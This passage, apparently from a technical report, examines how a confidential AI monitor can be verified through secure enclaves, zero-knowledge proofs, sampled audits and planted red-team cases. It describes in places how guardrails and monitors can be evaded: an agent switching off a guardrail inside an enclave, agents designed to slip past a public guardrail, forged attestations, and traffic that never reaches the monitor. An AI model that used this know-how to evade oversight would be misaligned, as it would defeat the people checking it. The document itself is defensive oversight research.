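The auditor could test a monitor on invented conversations with known answers, then publish the monitor's recall and hash. The bank could check that its own alerts came from a monitor with the same hash, and the provider would not have to reveal the model. But the recall would be measured on the auditor's conversations, which might be easier or harder than the bank's.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, compressed to fit the available memory. They ran 500 prompts each from a multiple-choice exam, a summarisation task and a set of toxic chat messages. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on the same kind of processor without an enclave, and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

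| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on the multiple-choice exam | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word. At these speeds, an answer of 400 tokens takes more than three and a half minutes in the enclave and two seconds on the GPU. Most of the delay comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave slows the processor by only about 10%. The enclave also roughly doubles the cost of using the processor because it needs a larger machine. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives a multiple of 21.7, but that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave.

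The prototype is fast enough for an occasional test but too slow to screen a bank's daily traffic. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times. The lower exam score is also a reason for caution, because their procedure allows an owner to test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with proof that the compressed model was made from the full one. The two may well make different mistakes, so the compressed monitor's recall would only approximate the recall of the monitor in use.

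### What a proof of execution leaves out

Jin and colleagues address a situation closer to live monitoring. A developer offers an AI agent to the public and advertises that a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's actions and replies, is always on, but users cannot see whether it is. In proof-of-guardrail, an enclave loads and measures a public guardrail program, then loads the developer's private agent and routes everything the agent receives or sends through the guardrail. Each reply can carry an attestation.

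The researchers tried this with an OpenClaw agent, an open-source assistant that can use tools, again on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclave added 34% to response times on average, and producing an attestation took another tenth of a second. The rented machine cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a typical one that could run the agent without an enclave. Verification failed, as it should, in all ten trials in which the researchers altered a line of the guardrail's code and in all 200 in which they changed the attestation or the reply. These trials confirm that the verification code works as intended, but they did not include an attack on the enclave itself.

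The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof that it ran. Llama Guard 3, the model Jin and colleagues used to detect unsafe content, had a recall of 54% and a precision of 59% on unsafe messages. At that recall, a monitor would catch 108 of the 200 harmful conversations in the running example and have a valid attestation for each of the 92 it missed. They therefore warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

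Jin and colleagues identify two further gaps. A dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it, as with the open model in the signed plan. The measurement also does not cover the agent, because the enclave loads it later, so an agent that can run commands inside the enclave might switch the guardrail off. They recommend limiting the developer's part to text instructions that cannot execute anything.

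In the experiment, the guardrail program ran in the enclave but called Llama Guard through an outside company's service. The attestation therefore covered the guardrail program but not Llama Guard, so the user had to trust the outside service to run the right model. This limitation matters more for a confidential monitor, because a bank's monitor built this way would also have to send the bank's conversations out of the enclave.

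### Settings outside the measurement

An attestation covers only what the hardware measured. The security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing WhatsApp's system before its launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 problems, eight of high severity. Several would have let an attacker undermine the system while the attestation still looked valid.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in which the enclave read a file of settings after the hardware had taken the measurement, so the measurement did not cover those settings. One setting, LD_PRELOAD, makes a program load extra code when it starts. A malicious Meta employee could have used it to insert code that copied every message to another server. Someone running a monitor with the same flaw could suppress flags for a favoured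 customer or add a secret search.

The measurement also omitted the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A hypervisor could have used false tables to invent a device with access to the enclave's memory. The phone also relied on the version number that the firmware reported, so old, vulnerable firmware could have reported a newer version and been accepted. Because the attestation included no nonce, an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have reused its attestation indefinitely and collected messages on a fake server.

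According to heise's *Writing Help*, the attestation was also not tied to processors that Meta controlled, so an attacker could have broken the protection of any suitable AMD chip, anywhere, and used that chip to impersonate WhatsApp's system.

Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch, partly fixed four, and explained why it left the other eight, all of low or informational severity. The phone now checks firmware versions against AMD's certificate, and Meta publishes a list of its authorised machines. Trail of Bits concludes that enclaves can support private AI features if developers get hundreds of details right, and expects other systems to have similar flaws. That conclusion seems fair, but before the review, a user who ran every check in the app would still have been exposed. The bank would need its own experts, or someone else's published audit, to confirm that the measurement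 includes everything that affects the monitor.

Even a complete measurement describes the software only as it was at startup. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who later takes over the operating system inside the enclave can replace programs or settings. Designers reduce this risk by leaving out everything the monitor does not need, including remote login and the tools for installing software.

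### Side channels, physical attacks and forged reports

An enclave hides its data but shares hardware with the rest of the machine, so the operator can watch how it uses that hardware. Timing and memory access patterns can reveal something about the data through leaks called side channels. For example, if a monitor sends suspicious conversations to a second model for closer reading, an operator who can see the extra traffic can guess which ones it flagged. To guard against this, Meta's design hides the size of the traffic to any model that classifies messages.

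Chip makers leave much of this problem to their customers. In April 2026, researchers showed that a malicious cloud host could infer data from Intel's protected virtual machines by watching how they used the cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says software inside the enclave can prevent the attack if developers follow the company's guidance. Researchers also demonstrated similar leaks through features that divide cache and memory bandwidth between programs. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds that the company's enclaves are not meant to resist these techniques.

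Physical attacks can be more damaging. In TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published in October 2025, an attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing through. Because the same value at the same address produces the same encrypted text, the researchers could compile a dictionary from encrypted to plain text, as Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes. They used this method to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. Someone with such a key can sign a report for software that never ran. Enclaves withstand a compromised operating system but fall to cheap physical attacks, according to the subheading of Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

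Neither AMD nor Intel changed its policy. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel took the same position. AMD sometimes does more than its policy requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes, starting in December 2025, for a different attack that also needs physical access. GPUs can also be exposed to physical attacks. Meta acknowledges that the memory of its Nvidia GPUs and the links between them are unencrypted, and it relies partly on nobody selling equipment for tapping those links.

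Fabricked, an attack from 2026, needs no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, it exploits the way AMD's server processors set up their internal connections at startup. A malicious cloud host can use it to read and change an enclave's memory and forge its attestation, and the attack worked every time. Fabricked is harder to dismiss than TEE.fail because protection from a malicious host is the main reason to use an enclave.

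### Trust in the chip maker

Every attestation depends on a company that makes or certifies the keys, which Gloria Z considers the hardest part of the arrangement to accept. Anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce a valid attestation for any measurement without having the chip. The bank cannot inspect how AMD or Intel handles those keys or examine the inside of a finished processor.

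With Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the cloud provider itself signs the attestation. That is reasonable when a bank wants protection from an AI company and already trusts Amazon with its data. It is much less useful when Amazon operates the monitor, because Amazon would then be vouching for its own conduct. Amazon does operate the monitor for customers who use Claude through Bedrock.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. A forger would then have to break the enclave of whichever manufacturer the reader trusts. But every enclave holds a copy of the confidential material, so breaking any one of them exposes it. A bank would have to decide whether it was more worried about a false result or a leak. In the longer term, Gloria Z places more hope in chips with published designs, such as those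 of the OpenTitan and Caliptra projects, although publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it.

### The unmonitored copy

An attestation describes only one enclave. *Auditor in a box* distinguishes a positive commitment, which is proof that the claimed process is happening, from a negative commitment, which is proof that nothing else is. A signed plan provides only the positive commitment. The provider could run the agreed monitor while running a second one elsewhere that searches the same conversations for union organisers.

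Encrypting the stored conversations can keep a second monitor from reading them if the bank holds the keys and releases them only to an enclave with the agreed measurement. But the provider's model has to read each conversation to answer it. Unless the model also runs in an enclave, the provider can copy the conversation before encrypting it.

The opposite problem is that some conversations may never reach the monitor, for example because the provider sends them to an older system to save money. The bank could compare the number of conversations in the monitor's attested results with the number on its bill, which would expose a large gap without anyone reading the text. This comparison would not reveal a second monitor, because the official one would still have processed every conversation.

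*Auditor in a box* proposes relying on people for the negative commitment. An outside auditor with access to the company's systems would look for other uses of the data and return regularly to confirm that the approved monitor was still connected to live traffic. The hardware would reduce how often the auditor needs to visit, but someone would still have to inspect the site in person.

Between states, the concern is usually that one is hiding an AI model. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs in which 99% of the computing power runs approved software and attests to it. The remaining 1% could perform 10^24 operations in roughly 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Inspectors would have to account for all the computing power, perhaps by measuring electricity use and network traffic, or by giving GPUs surprise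 tasks that they can finish in time only if the declared model is already in memory. Gloria Z thinks there is no settled way to limit unaccounted computing power tightly enough.

### Which threats matter to a bank and which to a state

The usual commercial adversary is a provider that wants to cut corners or an employee who wants to look at the data. Either could succeed without a sophisticated attack if the measurement omits an important setting or the client forgets to check that the report is fresh. The bank should also worry about unmonitored copies, which require no more technical skill than running another program. It should worry about software attacks by the host too, such as Fabricked, because a rogue administrator could carry them out without physical access to the hardware.

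Physical attacks matter less when the bank and the AI company both rent machines from a large cloud provider. Neither can open the servers, and the cloud company has locks, cameras and a reputation to protect. The attacks matter more when an AI company runs the monitor in its own data centre, because it then physically controls the hardware that is supposed to keep it in check. They also matter more if overseers accept attestations from any genuine chip, because a dishonest provider could buy one server, extract its key in private and forge reports for all the others. A list of authorised chips, like the one Meta now publishes, prevents the use of a chip from elsewhere unless the dishonest party controls the list.

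Collusion by the chip maker is a remote danger for most banks, but it could be decisive for two hostile states, because a government may be able to pressure manufacturers in its own country and has plenty of time alone with its own servers. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on chip makers based in one country.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that tries to avoid any digital component that both sides have to trust. Devices on the network cables record the traffic, and the inspecting side receives only signed hashes of that record. The inspecting side can later pick a random part of the record and require the other side to submit the original data to a secure evaluation environment, which reports in a format both sides have agreed on. The design relies on repeated computation and cross-checks instead of trust in a single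 chip, and would replace them with zero-knowledge proofs if those became practical.

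## Proving a monitor's result with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof could show overseers what a monitor did without requiring them to trust a chip maker. It proves that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. Its security depends on mathematics and standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the assumption that nobody can find two files with the same hash.

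### A small example

Suppose a bank has four conversations and a crude monitor. The monitor counts the mentions of malware and passwords in each conversation, multiplies the counts by secret weights of 3 and 2, and adds the results. It flags any conversation that scores at least 5.

| Conversation | Mentions of malware | Mentions of passwords | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
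| B | 0 | 2 | 4 | No |
| C | 2 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The bank wants to convince the overseers that the monitor raised two flags, without showing them the conversations or the weights. It first commits to each conversation m by picking a long random number r and publishing Hash(m, r). Nobody can test guesses about the conversation against this hash without knowing r. The bank can't substitute another conversation later, because the new conversation's hash would not match. It commits to the weights in the same way.

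Next, the bank writes the monitor's calculation as a set of conditions on whole numbers. With s for the score and b for the flag (1 for yes, 0 for no), each conversation must satisfy:

- s = 3 × malware + 2 × passwords
- b × (b − 1) = 0, so b is either 0 or 1
- b × (s − 5) + (1 − b) × (4 − s) ≥ 0, so b is 1 exactly when s is at least 5

Further conditions tie these numbers to the published commitments and require the four flags to add up to 2.

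A proof system combines all the conditions into a claim about polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so if even one condition is false, a check at a random point will almost certainly fail. The overseers can therefore check a few random points instead of every step. The bank mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the values at those points reveal nothing about the conversations.

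### What the proof establishes

A valid proof shows the overseers that the committed monitor, run on the committed conversations, raised two flags. If an auditor has already tested a monitor with the same commitment, the overseers also know that the tested version ran.

They do not learn whether the flags were right. The proof would be just as valid if someone were stealing passwords in conversation B. They also do not learn whether the bank left out a fifth conversation or edited one of the other four before committing to it. It would help if someone other than the bank recorded the commitments as the conversations took place. OpenAI's system already keeps an index entry for each record it writes to a customer's storage, and that entry could include a commitment.

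Whoever computes the proof needs both the conversations and the monitor's weights in readable form. A zero-knowledge proof hides them only from the person checking it. If the monitor were an open model, a bank could produce the proof alone, but a provider with a secret model would have to give the bank its weights.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using multi-party computation. Each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking shares and distributes the shares among several computers. For example, the number 7 could become 52, 81 and 74, which add up to 207, or 7 if one keeps only the last two digits. The computers can add and multiply the secret numbers by working on the shares, without any computer seeing the numbers themselves. The bank and the provider could each run one of the computers.

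Lycklama and colleagues designed their framework, Arc, for audits that take place long after the original computation, when someone might give the auditors different data from what the model received. Arc gives each client a short cryptographic receipt that ties together the training data, the model, the client's input and the result. Before an audit begins, the computers check everyone's data against the receipt. The other participants can identify anyone who sabotages the audit. The researchers found their check up to 10,000 times faster and up to a million times more compact than earlier methods.

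Multi-party computation can still be expensive, because the computers must exchange messages to multiply shared numbers. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training a small image-recognition network this way, with protection against cheating, could require 5 petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000 in cloud fees.

### The cost of early audits

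Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs instead. In their system, ZkAudit, a developer commits to its training data and its model's weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Anyone can then propose an audit, meaning a calculation on the data and the weights. If the developer agrees, it publishes the result with a proof. The researchers priced several audits:

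- Checking whether a film recommender ranks an item suspiciously low cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point.
- Checking whether any of 1,020 training images resembled a copyright holder's work cost $108.
- Checking how recommendations would change if the training had been different cost $8,456, because the developer has to prove a second round of training.

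A bank could ask a provider to use the copyright audit to prove that none of the bank's conversations were in the monitor's training data.

Checking a ZkAudit proof took about a hundredth of a second, but proving a single training step on one image took up to 328 seconds, even for small models. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it does not detect tampering that happens before the developer commits to the training data.

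### Proving times for language models

A language model needs the same kinds of conditions as the toy monitor, but far more of them. Table lookups are one of the basic steps in such a proof, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, counts about 700 billion of them for a 32-billion-parameter model processing a single text of 16,384 tokens. In 2024, zkLLM, the best-known system for language models, could take almost 15 minutes to prove one answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

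Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from that model. Solberg's system, Sable, does the same for open models. The figures below come from Solberg's comparison, except for FlashProve's overhead, which comes from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

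| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Tokens proved per second on one GPU | About 111 | About 44 |
| Overhead compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
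| Hides the model's weights | Yes | No |

Proving time can grow more slowly than model size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how developers trained a model, reports that a model about 100 times larger took about eight times as long to prove (131 seconds instead of 16 for 512 tokens).

Suppose a bank wanted proofs for 1,000,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU would need about 107 days. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, so a million proofs of that length would cost $64,000. A thousand proofs would cost $64, which is cheap enough to audit a random sample regularly.

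By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice to follow a given text. That is a serious limitation for a chatbot but would be enough for a monitor that answers only yes or no, if the instructions and the conversation fit within 1,024 tokens.

Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because GPUs round their calculations in ways that vary slightly from run to run. Sable's version chooses the same next token as the original about 86% of the time. FlashProve's differs from the original at 7% to 9% of positions, depending on the text. A provider would have to use the whole-number monitor on live traffic and measure its recall separately, because it might miss different conversations than the original does.

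These systems are mainly for customers who know what they asked and want to check the provider's work. The bank could use Sable to check an open monitor. Overseers who are not allowed to read the conversations could not safely use Sable, because its proofs reveal some of the model's internal values. They would need a proof that hides the conversation as well as the weights.

### Checking a sample of the answers

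If proving everything takes too much computation, an auditor can ask for a few proofs at random. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) assume that a provider who cheats to save money must cheat often to gain much. Their auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. Once the answers arrive, the auditor reveals its identity and asks the provider to prove how it produced them. The auditor writes the requests itself, so the audit uses no customer data.

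If the provider cheats on a share α of requests, and each audit of a dishonest answer exposes it with probability d, the chance that N audits expose nothing is

(1 − α × d)^N

With α = 10% and d = 1%, about 3,000 audits bring this down to 5%.

The researchers chose a low value for d because some cheating is hard to distinguish from ordinary rounding errors. The provider records the scores its model gives to possible next tokens, and the audit compares them with an exact recalculation. This comparison detected 42% to 99% of the dishonest answers when the researchers substituted a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% when they ran the right model at lower precision.

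Keeping the necessary records slowed normal service by 1% or less, but each audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary one. The prototype runs the recalculation in an Intel enclave instead of producing a zero-knowledge proof, so it still depends on trusting Intel. A zero-knowledge version would probably be slower.

This method should catch a provider that uses a cheaper monitor for a tenth of its traffic. It would miss a provider that switches the monitor off for one favoured customer, because none of the auditor's requests would come from that customer's account.

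*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a random sample of the calculation behind a single answer. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the model's calculation. The client picks a random output value, checks that it follows from the values feeding into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Checking isolated values worked badly because substituted models mostly differed from the real one in the late layers. Following a path takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes, but it only detects models that behave quite differently from the right one. It also reveals the values along the path, including part of the input, so overseers who may not see the conversations could not use it without further protection.

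*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request. For continuous, high-volume checks, it recommends sampling or secure hardware, which require less computation.

### Proving what is on a secret list

Some monitors compare files with a list of known illegal images. The list has to stay secret, since offenders could use it to find out which images would escape detection. But users then cannot tell whether anything else is on it.

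Apple faced this objection in August 2021, when it announced a plan to detect child sexual abuse images among photos that users uploaded to iCloud. Each iPhone would compute a perceptual hash of a photo, a fingerprint designed to survive resizing and similar changes, and compare it with an encrypted list. The phone would not learn whether a photo matched. Apple could examine an account's matching photos only once there were about 30, and an employee would then review them. Critics warned that governments could press Apple to add political images to the list. Apple said it would include only images on the lists of at least two child-safety organisations in different countries, but users could not inspect the resulting list. Apple delayed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022.

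*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes three public checks for systems that compare users' photos with a secret list. Outside groups could certify that they approve the list, and the public could verify the certification without seeing the entries. The service could prove that a particular lawful image, such as a protest poster, is not on the list. Users would eventually find out if the system had wrongly matched one of their photos.

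These checks would have addressed part of the criticism of Apple. But a proof of absence covers only the images that someone thinks to ask about, and a government could also pressure the certifying groups. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer acknowledge that technology alone cannot settle whether people should trust the list.

Proofs of absence are weaker for monitors that follow written instructions. A provider could prove that its secret instructions do not contain the words "political affiliation", but the instructions might describe a search for political affiliation in other words.

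### When correctness depends on a judge

A proof that a monitor raised 1,160 flags is about an ordinary calculation, but a person has to decide which conversations are harmful before anyone can prove that the monitor caught 80% of them.

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that no general method can verify such claims while keeping the data hidden. In one of their examples, an AI system uses an employee's medical records to assess whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to check the conclusion but should not see the records, and the conclusion depends on a physician's judgement of them.

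They model the outside judgement as an oracle f, which answers any question put to it. The person making the claim, called the prover, has secret data w. The prover claims that a calculation D, which can consult the oracle, accepts w together with a public conclusion x:

D^f(x, w) = 1

A satisfactory method would let an honest prover convince the person checking (the verifier), prevent a dishonest prover from doing so, and keep the verifier from learning w. According to the theorem, no method does all three for some calculations. This holds even if the verifier may work much longer than the calculation takes. It also holds if the method may leak some information about w, as long as the verifier cannot recover w in full or find other data that would pass the same check.

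The proof uses a table of random zeros and ones. With m columns, the table has 2^m rows, each with its own label. The prover claims that at least one row is all zeros, and the secret is that row's label. Here is a small table with three columns:

| Row label | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
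| **101** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone reading an entry has to give the oracle the row's label and the column number. Chiesa and colleagues compare the labels to the structures of possible drugs and the columns to laboratory tests, with zero meaning a pass. Nobody can order a test without disclosing the drug's structure. A table with 100 columns would have 2^100 rows, far too many to search, so the verifier could not find the right one alone.

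The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the real table has no row of zeros. This happens about 37% of the time, and the claim is then false.
2. A dishonest prover picks a row at random, say 101, and pretends that it contains only zeros. It then follows the honest prover's instructions exactly, using the altered table.
3. The verifier consults the real table, which differs from the altered one only in row 101. If the verifier never reads that row, everything it sees is the same as if the altered table were real.
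4. If the altered table were real, the claim would be true and the verifier would have to accept it. With the real table, the verifier has to reject it.
5. To tell the two cases apart, the verifier must read row 101. It needs the label to do that, and the label is the secret.

A method could occasionally fail, but not rarely enough to be useful. Write α for the chance that the verifier rejects a true claim, β for the chance that it accepts a false one, and ε for the chance that the secret gets out. Chiesa and colleagues show that, for large tables,

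α + β + ε ≥ (1 − 1/2^m)^(2^m) > 0.36

so at least one of the three must be 12% or more.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every calculation, but not methods for particular ones. A real physician's answers aren't random, and some questions to a physician reveal little about the patient. Judging a conversation looks closer to the case where the question reveals the private information, because the natural question to put to the judge is the conversation itself.

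### Why debate does not help

Debate is a proposed way for people to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge. The second system can greatly reduce the judge's work, since it has a reason to point out the first one's errors. Chiesa and colleagues show that adding a second system does not solve the privacy problem.

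If both systems know the secret, either could be dishonest and tell it to the judge. If only the system defending the claim knows it, the judge and the opponent can be treated as one verifier, which faces the same table and so must also learn the secret row. The result assumes that the opponent can do its part in a reasonable amount of time, so it does not cover debates in which the opponent needs unlimited computing power.

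### Having the judge sign each answer

The impossibility arises because the verifier can confirm an answer only by asking the question again. Chiesa and colleagues avoid this by having the judge digitally sign each question together with its answer. Anyone with the judge's public key can check the signature, but only the judge can produce it.

The prover gives the verifier a zero-knowledge proof that it has a complete set of questions and answers, that the judge's signature on each is valid, and that the calculation accepts them. Sending all the signed answers instead would reveal the data through the questions. Checking signatures is an ordinary calculation, so the theorem no longer applies. This method works for every calculation that consults a judge, given a standard assumption about hash functions, and requires little work from the verifier.

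The bank could use the same approach to prove its monitor's recall on a sample:

1. The overseers pick conversations at random from the list of commitments.
2. A reviewer with permission to read them labels each one harmful or harmless, and signs the conversation and label together.
3. The bank proves that the labels belong to the chosen conversations and that the monitor flagged, say, 80% of those labelled harmful.

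The overseers would learn the percentage without seeing a conversation or a label. They would have to trust the reviewer, who reads everything in the sample, to sign only honest judgements and to keep the conversations and the signing key secret. A bank employee may not be neutral enough. A secure enclave could sign a program's answers, but the overseers would then have to trust the chip maker again.

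The mathematics also requires a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question. A human reviewer might not, so a bank could resubmit an awkward conversation until the reviewer labelled it harmless. In Chiesa and colleagues' construction, the signer repeats its earlier answer when it receives the same question again. To do the same, a human reviewer would have to keep a record of past decisions, and that record would also be confidential.

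## Red-teaming the monitor with invented cases

Chiesa and colleagues' method needs a reviewer who is allowed to read the conversations. Overseers don't need one if they write the conversations themselves. A planted case is a test item placed among the items that a monitor screens. Its writer already knows whether the monitor should flag it, so nobody has to read a customer's text to check whether the monitor was right. Security teams call this red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

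### Planting cases in live traffic

Suppose an outside auditor wants to test the monitor that screens the bank's conversations, and the bank agrees. The test could run as follows:

1. The auditor writes violations for each category that the monitor should catch. Some are blatant and some subtle, and they use the languages that the bank's staff use. A slow attack needs several conversations, so Houze's two questions, asked a week apart, would count as one case.
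2. The auditor writes harmless look-alikes, such as a bank engineer asking how attackers steal passwords in order to stop them. Without these, a monitor that flagged every mention of passwords would get a perfect score.
3. The auditor publishes a hash of the full list of cases and correct answers. Nobody can then drop or relabel an awkward case after seeing the results.
4. Test accounts send the conversations along the same route as everyone else's. They also send ordinary traffic, since an account that did nothing but plan break-ins would be unusually easy to catch.
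5. The auditor records what happens to each case at every stage: whether the system stored it, whether the monitor flagged it, whether later filters kept the flag, and whether an alert record reached the bank's security team.
6. Once the team has decided what to do about an alert, the auditor reveals that it was a test. The auditor then removes the planted cases from the monitor's statistics, and the bank makes sure that nobody suspends an account or calls the police over them.

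Giving the same conversations to a copy of the monitor in a laboratory would miss faults in the rest of the system, though it would take less work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such fault. A setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use turned off blocking in chats with its contractors. It also turned off logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. One test question about a biological weapon, sent from a contractor's account, would probably have exposed the problem.

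Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected chats. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, and 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. Overseers who can't read the text need a careful record of their own tests, or they could mistake those tests for a wave of attacks.

### What 80 catches out of 100 mean

If the monitor flags 80 of 100 planted violations, the best estimate of its recall is 80%. Another hundred cases of the same kind might have produced 75 catches or 86, so the auditor should report a range. A standard formula for this, the Wilson interval, is

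(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught (0.8), n is the number of cases (100) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 71% to 87%. More cases narrow the range, but slowly:

| Planted violations | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 61% to 91% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

An auditor who divides 100 cases evenly among four categories has only 25 in each, which is too few to say much about any one category.

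The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the auditor wrote ten stories and reworded each one ten times. If the monitor treats all versions of a story alike, the test effectively contains ten cases, and catching eight of ten gives an interval of 49% to 94%. Language models make rewording easy, so an auditor can easily overcount cases this way.

The look-alikes need to be counted separately. If the monitor flags 10 of 100 look-alikes, its false positive rate on them is 10%. This is higher than the 0.1% in the running example because the auditor chose conversations that were hard to tell from violations. The test can't measure the monitor's precision on the bank's real traffic, which was 14%. In the test, 80 of the 90 flags were correct, or 89%, but only because the auditor planted as many violations as look-alikes.

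Planted cases become more useful when the bank's staff also read the real flags. In the running example, they would find 160 correct flags. If recall is 80%, there were about 200 harmful conversations in all, and the interval for recall puts the number between roughly 185 and 225. That would rule out the situation with 16,000 harmful conversations, which neither the flag count nor the bank's reading could exclude, but only if the monitor catches real violations about as often as invented ones.

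### Flags that never reach a person

A monitor's flags often pass through further filters, which discard those that look like false alarms before people see the rest. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how OpenAI and Anthropic monitor the AI agents that work inside their own companies. This monitoring is offline, meaning that the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted. Both companies test it with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take.

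GovAI found that outsiders cannot judge from the published results how well either system works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic transcripts, but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. Suppose the monitor flags 80 of 100 attacks and a second filter throws out 36 of the 80. The company could truthfully publish a flag rate of 80%, although reviewers would see only 44 of the attacks.

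The real filters have to discard most flagged transcripts. According to the company's own figures, collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50, or one in 2,000. The filters presumably pick out serious cases far better than chance, but nobody outside the company can tell how much better.

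Some transcripts never reach the monitor. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating all happened in a part of its operations where monitoring sampled only 0.2% of activity. Even a perfect monitor would miss 499 of every 500 transcripts there. An auditor who gave test transcripts directly to the monitor would not notice this gap in coverage.

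OpenAI instead reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure missed violations on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests and red-teaming.

GovAI wants companies to publish the share of activity they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time it takes to detect an attack. It also recommends making the attacks realistic, since these numbers mean little if the attacks don't resemble real ones.

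Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can read their own agents' transcripts, so confidentiality does not explain these gaps. An auditor could produce the same figures for a bank's monitor, because the auditor wrote the planted conversations and can follow them without reading anyone else's. But the last stages take place inside the bank, so the bank would have to report what its analysts did.

### How far invented cases resemble real ones

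The interval of 71% to 87% accounts for chance in the choice of cases, but not for the possibility that real violations differ from the planted ones. Suppose 60% of real violations resemble the planted ones, and the monitor catches 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. Its true recall is then 56%. Planting another 10,000 cases of the same kind would narrow the interval around 80% without moving it closer to 56%.

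Invented cases are likely to differ from real ones. The auditor can invent only the attacks they think of, and the monitor's developers have probably thought of many of the same ones. Real offenders also have something to lose, so they are likely to be less explicit than a writer who wants the violation to be unmistakable.

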